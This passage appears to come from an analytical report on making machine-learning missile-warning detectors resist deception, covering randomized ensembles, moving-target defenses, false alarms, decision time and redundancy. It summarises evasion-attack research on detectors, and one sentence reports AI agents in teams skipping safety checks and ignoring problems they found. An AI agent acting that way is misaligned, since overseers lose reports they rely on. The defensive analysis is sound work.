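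If the attacker strikes whenever it has a disguise that could work, the random draw reduces missed attacks only from 10 to 8 percent. The draw has a larger effect on the attacker's confidence. Against the fixed model, the attacker would sometimes be certain of success, but against the draw it could never be more than 20 percent sure. This helps a defender a lot if it believes that attackers need near-certainty, but very little otherwise. A majority vote among the five models would do better than either method in this example, because the other four models would outvote the one that was fooled.

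When nobody is trying to fool the detector, randomizing also misses more attacks than always using the best model. If one model misses 1 percent of ordinary attacks and another misses 3 percent, choosing between them with equal probability misses 2 percent on average. Randomizing is most useful against a disguise that fools most of the models but not all of them. A majority vote would miss such an attack every time, while a random draw would sometimes catch it.

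Even then, crews might do better to see every model's result. If eight models report nothing and two report an attack, the disagreement could be a reason to look more closely at the track or check it against another sensor. Crews would not see that disagreement if a random draw passed on only one model's result.

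## Replacing the detector over time

Choosing randomly among several models keeps an attacker from knowing which one will process an attack, but the models stay the same. A moving-target defense changes the deployed detector over time, so what an attacker has learned about it goes out of date. How well this works depends mostly on how much the new detector differs from the old one.

### From network addresses to decision boundaries

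The idea comes from network security. Intruders usually study a network before they break in, and administrators can spoil that preparation by changing how its systems are configured. They can change the ports (numbered channels) a service uses to accept connections, or load programs into a different part of a computer's memory each time they run. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) describes each such change as effectively resetting the attacker's information.

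This works because a service runs equally well on thousands of different ports, so knowing yesterday's port doesn't help an attacker find today's. A detector's decision boundary can't be changed as freely, because it has to separate missiles from harmless events, and the training data largely determine where it lies. Two detectors that separate these well have to agree on most inputs, and they will probably share some wrong answers too.

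Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, distinguish dynamic from hybrid schemes. A dynamic scheme may answer the same input differently each time, usually because it picks a new model for every input, as a randomized ensemble does. A hybrid scheme keeps giving the same answer until something triggers a change, such as a set number of inputs, so between changes it is as predictable as a single fixed model.

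### How Morphence-2.0 builds and replaces its models

Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022), in *Morphence-2.0*, describe a hybrid scheme for image classifiers. It starts with one accurate base model and turns it into a pool of ten "student" models in three steps:

1. The program adds random noise to the base model's parameters, with different noise for each student. More noise makes the students more varied but less accurate.
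2. It retrains each student on its own altered copy of the original training images, which might be shifted or rotated. If a student's accuracy doesn't recover, the program starts again with less noise.
3. It gives some of the students adversarial training, five of the ten for handwritten digits and nine of the ten for small color photographs. It leaves the others alone because adversarial training lowers accuracy on normal images.

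When an image arrives, a filter measures how far it lies from the training data. Unusual images go to the students with adversarial training, and ordinary ones go to the rest. The system then uses the prediction of the student with the highest confidence in that group.

After 1,000 images, the system discards the whole pool and switches to one prepared in advance. If K pools are ready, each serves Q images and each image takes T seconds, then K × Q × T must exceed the time needed to build a new pool. With five pools ready, a tenth of a second per image and an hour to build a pool, each pool would have to serve more than 7,200 images.

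Amich and colleagues compared the system with a single adversarially trained model. The table shows the share of images each classified correctly.

| Attack | Digits, single model | Digits, Morphence-2.0 | Photographs, single model | Photographs, Morphence-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 99.6% | 75.4% | 83.3% |
| FGSM | 42.4% | 86.5% | 36.6% | 46.8% |
| PGD | 4.1% | 94.1% | 14.5% | 28.2% |
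| C&W | 0% | 92.3% | 1.3% | 45.1% |
| SPSA | 59.4% | 98.1% | 59.1% | 70.1% |

These are large gains, and the system was also more accurate on normal images. But in the FGSM, PGD and C&W tests, the attacker knew only the base model, not the students or the filter. Those rows therefore show how often an input built for one model also fools altered versions of that model, which is an easier test for the defense than an attack on the whole system. The filter is a particular worry. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites an early study in which attacks designed to account for detection methods defeated all ten methods examined.

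### Whether an old attack works on a new pool

Amich and colleagues also tested how much replacing the pool helps. They used the SPSA attack, which relies on repeated queries, to build altered images that fooled the first pool, then tried the same images on four later pools. About 87 percent of the altered digits stopped working, but only about 21 percent of the altered photographs did, so almost four in five photographs still fooled a pool that the attacker had never queried.

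All the pools came from the same base model and images, so they had a lot in common. Retraining the students on altered copies of the data made them only slightly more different. In a test on photographs without adversarial training, it lowered the share of SPSA attacks that transferred between students from 84 to 78 percent.

Replacing the pool more often would probably not help against an old attack. Each new pool is a variation on the same base model, so the attack has about the same chance against the second pool as against the fiftieth. Frequent replacement helps against an attacker who is still learning by querying the detector or stealing copies of it, because the attacker has less time to use what they learn.

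An attacker who obtains several versions can also do better than these figures suggest by using them together. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) studies how a company can replace an image classifier after someone has stolen it. If the replacement leaks too, the attacker can look for inputs that fool both versions, and these are more likely to fool the next one.

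Adversarial training may make this worse. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that inputs built to fool adversarially trained models also fool other models significantly more often than inputs built to fool ordinary models. Inputs built to fool a stolen copy of a detector could therefore be more likely to fool its successors if the detector was adversarially trained.

Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *MorphStrata*, used a Morphence-style pool to forecast weather and electricity data, which are sequences of measurements and so a little closer to missile tracks than photographs are. In the most striking result, an attack raised a single model's error on household energy use to 3.86, while the pool's error stayed at 0.08. Adversarial training may explain much of this difference, because the pool's models had received it and the single model had not. In some of the weather tests, the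 pool did worse than the single model. Bhardwaj and colleagues never replaced the pool, and they left adaptive attackers to future work. Even without replacement, building the pool took 6 to 91 times as long as training the single model.

### Four moving-target defenses tested on malware detectors

Malware detection resembles missile warning in that an altered malicious program still has to run, much as a disguised missile still has to reach its target. Rashid and Such were the first to compare moving-target defenses for malware detectors. They tested two hybrid schemes, the original Morphence and DeepMTD, and two dynamic ones, MTDeep and StratDef. They included voting ensembles and a single adversarially trained network as baselines.

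One simulated attacker saw only the verdicts on files it submitted. A better-informed attacker also had the defenders' training data and knew which features the detectors used. Neither knew that the target was a moving-target defense, although Rashid and Such designed one of their attacks with that possibility in mind. The table shows the average share of altered programs that evaded detection, with the highest rate in parentheses.

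| Attack | Android, DREBIN data | Android, AndroZoo data | Windows, SLEIPNIR data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on the attacker's own models, using verdicts only | 56% (96%) | 50% (96%) | 13% (42%) |
| Repeated queries, using verdicts only | 72% (99%) | 90% (100%) | 69% (91%) |
| Repeated queries, with the training data | 85% (99%) | 80% (100%) | 91% (94%) |

The rates in the first row cover only programs that had already fooled the attacker's own models, so they overstate the chance that any given attempt would work. The other rows don't depend on that selection, and their results are even worse for the defenders.

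One reason is that most of the defenses changed little. When Rashid and Such submitted successful programs 100 times each, the programs got through on every try against all the defenses except StratDef. DeepMTD rebuilds its models only when the system is idle, and MTDeep always used the same model in these tests. Morphence renewed its pool of models, but an outsider could detect the change and estimate what triggered it. StratDef varied its answers more and stopped over 99 percent of the attacks in the first row on the AndroZoo data, but it did much worse against repeated queries.

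Veto voting, which flags a program if any model does, is another use of the OR rule. It was among the hardest defenses to evade even though it never changes, but it produced many more false alarms than most of the others.

In another test, the closest parallel to missile warning, the attacker had the training data but received no verdicts while building the attack. More than 55 percent of the altered programs got past the moving-target defenses on the DREBIN data, and in most cases more than 80 percent did on the AndroZoo data. Most defenses held up well on the Windows data, where the attacker could add features to a program but not remove any. Missile designers are also limited in what they can change, so the Windows result may be more relevant, but nobody has published a comparable measurement for missiles. All these tests concern evasion, so they don't show whether replacing a detector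 also stops spoofing.

Rashid and Such make five recommendations:

- Check that the defense really does change its answers.
- Combine different families of models, such as neural networks and decision trees.
- Let time or chance trigger the changes, not the users' activity.
- Assume that the defense's settings will leak.
- Watch for signs of an attack in progress.

The advice about triggers also applies to missile warning. At 6,500 potential missile events a month, a detector replaced after every 1,000 inputs, as in Morphence, would change about every five days. But outsiders can affect how many events the sensors record, so replacing the detector on a secret schedule would be safer than replacing it after a set number of events.

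A later study shows that replacement can work well if the new model is different by design. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) examined a model that helps Gmail choose which malware scanner should check an attachment. Google had published the model, and changing 13 bytes of a malicious file misled it 90 percent of the time. The researchers then developed a hardened version, assuming that Google could keep a few details secret. Even a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded against it only 20 percent of the time, and Google put the new version into service.

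### New parameters and new information

A replacement can change a detector's parameters, the information it uses, or both. Retraining on the same data from new random starting values changes only the parameters. Ding and colleagues found that versions made this way tend to be similar and share many weaknesses, and that changing the order of the training examples makes little further difference. Methods that train several models to have different weaknesses don't solve the problem either. One of them, DVERGE, still had a transfer rate of 79 percent among five models. The owner must also decide in advance how many models to train, without knowing how many will leak.

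Their own method gives each version some extra training data that has nothing to do with the task. Each version learns different irrelevant patterns, which give it different weaknesses. In tests on pictures of objects, medical images and faces, the new versions resisted attacks based on their predecessors significantly better than versions made by other methods. This is useful against stolen models, but the extra data contain nothing about missiles, so if a kind of launch is missing from the training data, every version will be trained without it.

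Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* that if an attacker learns to imitate harmless inputs in every feature a detector measures, retraining can't separate attacks from harmless inputs, because they look the same in the data. The defender then needs to collect data on new features, which takes time and money.

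Sethi and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some features in reserve. They trained detectors on a random half of the features in five datasets, including ones on phishing websites, mouse movements and handwritten digits. A simulated attacker learned to get past these detectors 99 percent of the time. The same inputs got past detectors trained on the unused half only 32 to 67 percent of the time. Those rates are high, presumably because the two halves partly measure the same things. Leaving out half the features lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points.

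Armed forces already do something similar when they keep certain radar modes unused in peacetime. But Sethi and colleagues intend the hidden features for recovery after an attack, and a nuclear first strike may leave no time for retraining. In missile warning, a held-back measurement would help only if it were already running and crews could see the result during the attack, which would make it a secret second detector rather than a replacement for the first.

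Engineers can also change the physical system that the sensors measure. In power grids, operators can slightly alter the electrical properties of some lines, so that false readings prepared for the old settings no longer match the grid. These changes raise operating costs. *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (2024) describes a scheme that makes them only after a learned detector has raised an alarm, to check whether the attack is real. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) proposes varying the changes each time, because attackers could learn a recurring pattern.

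A radar could make a similar check by varying its pulses. A real object reflects whatever reaches it, while a false echo prepared for the old pulses may not match the new ones. This could help expose spoofing, but it wouldn't reveal a missile the radar had missed. An infrared satellite only receives radiation, so its operators have less to vary.

### What replacement could do for missile warning

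Most moving-target schemes try to disrupt attackers who learn from a detector's outputs, but a missile-warning system gives outsiders little to learn from. That lack of feedback also makes it hard for a state that has stolen a copy of the detector to check whether the copy is current. After an unannounced replacement, the state would have to guess whether its disguise still worked.

The defender might not know about the theft, though. Ding and colleagues assume that the owner discovers each leak, partly because an attacker who uses a stolen model causes errors that the owner can notice. A state preparing a surprise attack would have good reason to wait until the day of the attack to use what it had learned. Replacing the detector regularly is therefore safer than waiting for evidence of a leak.

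Missiles change much more slowly than software. The Minuteman III, the current US land-based intercontinental missile, entered service in 1970. A state that built a disguise into a missile's design would have to rely on it for decades, through many versions of the other side's software. A careful planner would therefore look for a weakness that all versions are likely to share, rather than one peculiar to a single version. Attack plans can also last for decades, but a state can revise a plan more easily than a missile.

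Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a disguise exploits a gap in the simulator that produced the training data. Otherwise, it exploits a peculiarity of one version of the detector, which any new version has a 10 percent chance of sharing. If the new version is trained on data from the same simulator, the disguise still works with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37 percent, whether the detector has been replaced once or twenty times. If the new version is trained on data from a separate simulator with a 20 percent chance of having the same gap, the probability falls to 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 13 percent.

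The possible changes to a missile-warning detector therefore differ a lot in value:

| Change | What is new | What an attacker might still exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from new starting values | Only the parameters | Most of the old blind spots |
| A different type of model with the same data | How the model treats unfamiliar inputs | Gaps in the data, and weaknesses that transfer |
| Data from newly observed launches | Information about those weapons | Weapons and tactics that nobody has observed |
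| A simulator from a separate team | Different assumptions about an attack | Assumptions that both teams share |
| A sensor with another wavelength or viewing angle | New measurements of the same heat | Signals that look right in both measurements |
| A sensor that relies on different physics | A new kind of evidence | Inputs that deceive both kinds of sensor |

The changes near the top are the easiest to make often. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tests detectors that developers update every month with that month's malicious and harmless programs. New data about missiles arrive more slowly, and although missile-warning developers can learn from new launches, they have no data from a nuclear attack.

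The United States has recently made some of the larger changes by introducing the FORGE software and switching to newer infrared satellites, though its purpose was not to confuse attackers. Anyone who had studied the old satellites and software would have to redo at least part of that work. But moving from one generation of satellites to the next took decades, and even a small software update needs new testing before crews can rely on it.

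Before deploying an update, developers could collect inputs that fool the current detector and count how many also fool the replacement, as Amich and colleagues did with their pools. If most of them do, the update has probably not made an attacker's knowledge out of date. Even if few do, developers would still have to search the new version for its own blind spots.

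## The price in false alarms, lost minutes and complexity

How often crews would face a false alarm depends on both the error rate per event and the number of events they see. Suppose that 1,000 harmless events a year look enough like an attack to need a verdict. As before, each detector mistakes 1 percent of them for attacks and catches 95 percent of real attacks.

### From error rates to yearly counts

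| Rule | Expected false alarms a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Ordinary attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10 | Over 99.9% | 95% |
| AND | 0.1 | 10% | 90.25% |
| AND, with an error correlation of 0.1 | 1.1 | 66% | 90.7% |
| OR | 19.9 | Over 99.9% | 99.75% |
| Two of three | 0.3 | 26% | 99.3% |
| Random draw among equally good models | 10 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

The AND rule would raise a false alarm about once in ten years, but a small correlation between the detectors' errors would increase that to about once a year. The OR rule would raise one every two or three weeks. Requiring two out of three detectors to agree looks best overall, with a false alarm every three years or so, provided the third detector's errors are independent of the other two's.

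The number of events also rises in wartime. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missiles for a quiet shift at Buckley, while the two sides in recent wars may fire hundreds in a day. If a war brought ten times as many harmless events, every expected count in the table would rise tenfold, at a time when people were most ready to believe a false alarm. Even the AND rule would then produce a false alarm about once a year.

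Drawing a model at random for each event produces the same average number of false alarms as always using one model, but makes at least one false alarm much more likely. Suppose one kind of harmless event, such as a particular glint of sunlight, causes a false alarm in one model in ten and recurs 50 times a year. A system that picks one model at random and keeps it has a 90 percent chance of no false alarms from these events and a 10 percent chance of 50, for an average of five a year. A system that draws a new model for each event also averages five, but its chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 percent, and that chance already exceeds 50 percent after seven recurrences.

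The fixed model's mistake would at least be easy to diagnose, because it would recur with every glint until engineers corrected it. If the system picked one of the ten models at random each time, the same glint would cause a false alarm one time in ten, and crews would see no reason for it. A majority vote among the ten models would never raise this false alarm.

Extra sensors can also create false alarms. Turner (1969), in *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, modeled a hypothetical system that warns of an attack when it counts 11 apparent launches within five minutes. With about 20 false detections an hour, the system would issue roughly two false warnings a year if each detection came from a separate disturbance. But two sensors may pick up the same disturbance, and the software may count it twice. If all the false detections came in such pairs, the system would issue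 149 false warnings a year, and if they came in threes, more than 1,000. If the software failed to match the reports even 2.5 percent of the time, false warnings would roughly double.

Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also let an attacker launch more missiles without triggering the warning. A threshold of 11 would allow ten missiles in five minutes, and a threshold of 19 would allow 18.

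### What one false alarm costs

How many false alarms a country can tolerate depends on what each one triggers. Turner suggested that two a year might be acceptable if they only put forces on alert and other systems had to confirm the attack before any more serious response. For a warning that would launch missiles, the rate had to be "vanishingly small".

By this standard, the OR rule is good enough for calling a conference, since another 20 conferences a year would add little to the 78 that US officers held on possible threats in 1979. But even the AND rule's one false alarm in ten years is far too many for launching nuclear weapons. Two-sensor confirmation can reduce the number of cases that reach a president, but it can't replace the human checks that follow.

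A false alarm can also trigger responses that continue after it ends. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) reports that in June 1980 some 100 bomber crews started their engines during an alert that lasted three minutes and 12 seconds. Hart and Goldwater report that the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

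The other side may notice such movements and raise its own readiness. Pentagon officials saw no Soviet reaction in 1980, but they would not promise that another false alarm would also draw none. Borning treats the two countries' warning systems and forces as one connected system, in which a mistake on one side can lead to a response on the other. The connection is tighter in a crisis, when both sides are watching for signs of an attack and officers are slower to blame a computer.

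Borning retells a case from November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, in which four unrelated mistakes seemed to confirm one another. In one night, US commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and a Russian fleet moving through the Dardanelles. The jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the reports might set off NATO's war plan, which called for one massive nuclear attack.

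Frequent false alarms also make crews less willing to believe the next one. An operator who dismissed every alarm would be right every time until a real attack. It is hard to know how much this had affected crews by 1980, because NORAD had kept no records of false data caused by computer and communication faults. Its spokesmen thought such errors occurred two or three times a year.

Very rare alarms have the opposite effect. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, point out that a system that correctly reports "no attack" day after day can convince operators that it is more accurate than it is. If an AND rule raises one alarm in ten years, most crews will never have seen it make a mistake. They may then be too ready to believe the first alarm they see, which would help a spoofer.

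### Why theater warning accepts more false reports

In a regional war, a late warning usually does more harm than a false one. Short-range missiles arrive within minutes, and the warning mainly helps people protect themselves, for example by taking shelter. An unnecessary trip to a shelter does little harm, but a warning that arrives after the missile is useless.

The 2011 instruction from Strategic Command calls this approach "assured" warning, a slightly misleading name because it means the fastest report, not the most certain one. A report includes the estimated impact time and the area at risk, and updates follow as better data arrive. If a report proves false, the unit that sent it must cancel it immediately and tell the recipients over a conference line.

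To prevent accidental reports, the instruction also requires an operator in peacetime to take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one action, which saves a little time but removes a check when a false report could do the most damage.

The two missions have separate communication networks but share satellites and a control station. Hayes worries that an error in a regional war could spread quickly into the strategic system. One partial remedy is to apply different rules to the same data, with an OR rule for theater warnings and an AND rule for judging an attack on the United States. Crews would need to know which rule had produced each report, or they might mistake a fast, unconfirmed theater report for a confirmed strategic one.

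### How many minutes remain for a decision

Strategic warning allows more time, but waiting for radar uses up much of it. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and Borning estimates that the northern radars would detect it within about 15 minutes of launch. According to Falcone and colleagues, planners allow at least five minutes to launch a counterstrike. The other numbers in the table are illustrative because a submarine can fire from different distances.

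| Minutes | Intercontinental missile | Submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 12 |
| Launch to satellite report | 2 | 2 |
| Launch to radar confirmation | 15 | 5 |
| Needed to launch a counterstrike | 5 | 5 |
| Left after the satellite report | 23 | 5 |
| Left after radar confirmation | 10 | 2 |

In the time shown in the last two rows, crews must check the data, officers must hold a conference, someone must reach the president, and the president must hear the options and choose one. Waiting for radar takes 13 of the 23 minutes available for an intercontinental missile. For the submarine missile, it leaves almost no time for a considered decision.

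These numbers depend heavily on how long a launch takes, which experts have disputed. The McDonnell Douglas study, one of the declassified documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019), put the time at about 15 minutes, including 11 for the launch crews. At that speed, a president who waited 15 minutes for radar would have no time left. Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the early 1970s, thought crews needed three minutes at most, which would leave the president 12 minutes.

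Submarine-launched missiles could also attack the command system itself. A 1981 US defense report considered a case in which command and communication sites were attacked only 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the water's surface. It found no combination of equipment and procedures that could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in time, even with US forces already on high alert.

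Ensembles and random draws add little delay by comparison, because all the models can process the same data at once. But if three models indicate an attack and two don't, crews may need a minute to find out why, which is a tenth of the time left after radar confirmation. A system that shows several results therefore needs a rule for what crews should do if time runs out before they resolve a conflict.

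### Launching under attack or waiting for proof

These minutes matter most if a president wants to launch land-based missiles before an attack can destroy them. Their silos are in known places, so a well-aimed first strike might hit many of them. A 1978 Pentagon study found that a credible ability to launch under attack could deter such a strike by making Soviet leaders very unsure whether the strike would succeed. General Ellis of the Strategic Air Command told Congress that the option was useful because an enemy "cannot be certain it will not be used".

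This argument holds even if no one intends to launch on warning. In 1975, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, recommended developing the ability to launch on warning as a deterrent but not declaring it as a policy. They didn't think the survival of the land-based missiles was important enough to justify such a dangerous commitment.

The 1978 study accepted that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but argued that US policy should not force a president to do so. A year later, Odom thought the warning system wasn't good enough to establish that the missile fields were under attack. Many of the planned targets were Soviet silos that would already be empty. If the United States followed with a larger strike a few minutes later, explosions from its earlier strike could destroy many of the incoming US warheads.

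The physicist Richard Garwin proposed a compromise in which the United States would launch about 50 missiles unarmed and arm them in flight with a coded command. It would decide to launch based on data from several infrared satellites, without waiting for radar. This would save most of the time that dual phenomenology adds, and a mistaken launch would waste 50 missiles without setting off their warheads. Borning objected that the Soviet Union would see 50 missiles approaching and might retaliate before learning that they were unarmed. Garwin had calculated that random noise was extremely unlikely to imitate the arming code, but he did not account for the many other things that could go wrong.

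Falcone and colleagues propose "decide-under-attack", in which a president who receives a warning can order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proves false. The order would still stand if the president died or lost contact with the forces. The idea comes from James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. In support, Falcone and colleagues cite simulations in which hundreds of US land-based missiles survive a first strike. The US would also have fewer targets left to hit, since many Russian silos would be empty.

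They acknowledge that an enemy might fake an attack on several sensors and then cut communications to stop the president from cancelling the strike. They answer that other channels would still work, because no real attack would have damaged them. That is probably right in most cases, but presidents might also give a delayed order more readily because it feels safer. If they were ten times as likely to give it on a false alarm, and one cancellation in ten failed to get through, the risk of a mistaken strike would be the same as with an immediate order.

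Waiting without any standing order protects better against exploited blind spots, if the country is able to do it. A spoofed attack produces no explosions, so it can't pass the final test. An attack that evades the sensors defeats a plan to launch on warning, but not one that relies on submarines and other forces able to survive the first strike. The main objection is that the attack might destroy the president's ability to give orders, a concern raised in the 1981 report. Better protection for leaders and communications would therefore reduce some of the same risks as better detectors.

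### Changing detectors under strict configuration control

A moving-target defense depends on frequent changes, but US missile warning is managed to prevent unapproved ones. Under the 2011 instruction, a Missile Warning Functional Manager's Office is responsible for "strict control" of the system's architecture and operating procedures, which it exercises through operations review boards and configuration control boards. Strategic Command also certifies the satellite data for use in theater and strategic warning. Hayes says the purpose is to prevent uncoordinated changes from undermining the mission.

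Approval of upgrades has often been slow. Hart and Goldwater found that a typical upgrade took five to seven years, and that the system NORAD was using in 1980 was based on a 1968 concept. They blamed rules that treated warning computers like payroll computers. Newer software can be approved faster, but a detector that followed Morphence's schedule of changing after every 1,000 inputs would change every five days, and would still need a very different kind of approval.

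Testing takes time even without paperwork. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model misses fewer than 1 percent of launches, engineers need to test it on about 300 launches without a miss. At six to 20 missiles a shift, collecting that many new launches would take 15 to 50 shifts, so a detector replaced every five days might be out of service before its test was finished. Engineers can replay old launches for each new model, but a good result is weak evidence of how the model would handle launches unlike those in the recordings. With ten infrared models and ten radar models, they would also have 100 pairs to consider, and a problem might appear in only one of them.

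Each change can also introduce a new fault. Borning quotes an estimate that 20 to 50 percent of software fixes create another error. Retraining a model is different from fixing a program, but if each monthly replacement had a 20 percent chance of introducing a fault, the chance of at least one within a year would be 1 − 0.8¹², or 93 percent. Tests would catch some of these faults, but probably not the ones that appear only in unusual events.

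A sensible compromise is for the boards to approve a whole pool of models and the rules for switching among them, so that the system can change models without a new review each time. This gives up part of the benefit, because an attacker who stole the approved pool would know every detector in use until the next review.

Changing detectors also makes errors harder to reproduce. In June 1980, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration until the false missiles came back. If the system picks models at random, the one that made the mistake might not run again for some time, and with a moving-target defense it might no longer be in service. Engineers could solve most of this problem by recording the input data, the software version and the result of every draw, then replaying the event exactly. They would have to protect those records, because a spy could use them to learn how the system chooses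 its models.

The more immediate problem for operators would be that the same glint of sunlight might raise an alarm on Monday and pass unnoticed on Tuesday, so crews could no longer learn how the system usually behaves. The 2011 instruction treats releasing an event that doesn't meet the criteria as a false report, and failing to release one that does as a "mission failure". Operators working to those definitions need a stable idea of what each verdict means. Showing crews which model was deciding and how the others would have classified the same track would help, but then there would be less reason to let one model decide.

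Backup sites pose a similar problem. The instruction allows two ground sites to process satellite data at the same time, with one in charge and the other ready to take over. If each site drew its own model, a handover during an event could change the verdict. The sites could share each draw, but that would require another link that might fail. Borning points out that the redundancy that protects a system against failed parts also makes it more complex and adds new ways to fail. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* likewise says that needless complexity, along with poor development and maintenance, makes highly trustworthy systems harder to build.

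### Can more safeguards make warning less safe?

The political scientist Scott Sagan made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He warned that the rush to hire more guards at nuclear facilities after the September 11 attacks could make the facilities less secure, partly because any additional guard might help the terrorists.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tests Sagan's ideas in a simulation. An earlier version of the paper uses aircraft engines to explain the first problem. A second engine keeps the plane flying if the first one stops, but it could also catch fire and destroy the plane. Suppose each engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping during a flight and a 1 in 100,000 chance of such a fire, and the plane can fly on one engine. With one engine, about 101 in 100,000 flights would crash. With two, the number falls to 2.1,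 but it rises to 3 with three engines and 4 with four.

Whether extra models have this effect depends on how the system combines them. Suppose an enemy has a 1 percent chance of sabotaging any given model, independently of the others. With ten models, the chance that at least one is sabotaged is almost 10 percent. Under an OR rule, one sabotaged model is enough to raise a false alarm. If the system instead picks one model at random for each case, it uses the sabotaged one a tenth of the time. Under a majority vote, one sabotaged model normally can't change the result alone. But if all ten models use the same software library, the enemy needs to corrupt only that library, whatever the rule.

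Bunn (2004) similarly argues for larger guard forces in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, because one traitor among five guards could be disastrous, but one among 20 probably wouldn't matter much. A larger force can also require two people to be present for every critical task. Majority voting and requiring two actions to release a report apply the same principle to missile warning.

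Sagan's second concern was shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to do the job. He assumed that a single guard is 75 percent effective and that each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn showed how much the result depends on that assumption by multiplying each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 instead. If each of n guards has effectiveness e, and any one of them can stop the attack, the force succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

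| Guards | 15 points lost per added guard | Multiplied by 0.85 | Multiplied by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, two guards are best and six are useless. With the mildest form of shirking, every guard in the table adds some protection. Bunn found no public data showing which curve is closest to reality, but thought it implausible that six guards would be useless, since many facilities employ far more.

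Using several models might make the people around them less careful. A team might test its own model less thoroughly if it expected the others to catch any mistake, and crews might stop checking raw data once five models agreed. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when AI agents built software together. Agents in teams checked whether the whole system was safe less often than a single agent did, and more often ignored problems they found. For missile warning, the obvious precaution is to make one office responsible for the combined result as well as for each part.

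Sagan also warned that people may take greater risks because extra safeguards make them feel protected. The McDonnell Douglas analysts, for example, called the chance of simultaneous false alarms from two kinds of sensor "infinitesimal" while assessing whether it would be practical to launch missiles on warning. They were using the safety that a second sensor provides as a reason for a more dangerous policy. A government that adopted an ensemble and then shortened the time for human review could lose more safety than it had gained.

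In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, this kind of overconfidence left less margin for dealing with a traitor but didn't lower security by itself. Security fell when managers hired guards faster than they could supervise them. More infiltrators then got in, and managers responded to the decline by hiring still more guards. A warning system could have the same problem if developers added models faster than the review boards and test teams could examine them.

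Redundancy is still well justified when the added source can expose a mistake that the first one can't. In June 1980, direct connections to the sensors allowed officers to reject false data within minutes. Removing those connections would have made the system simpler but much more dangerous. A tenth model trained on the same infrared data is harder to justify, because it would also need testing and may repeat the mistakes of the other nine.

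Bunn suggests settling such questions with mock attacks that measure how well guard forces of different sizes perform. Engineers could similarly give warning crews invented tracks with verdicts from one, three or ten models, then compare how many attacks the crews miss and how many deceptions they accept. This would need a separate copy of the warning system, so that test data could not reach live displays as they did in November 1979. NORAD began using a separate test facility in September 1980. But crews in an exercise usually know that no missiles are coming, so they may check the data more calmly than they would in a real crisis.
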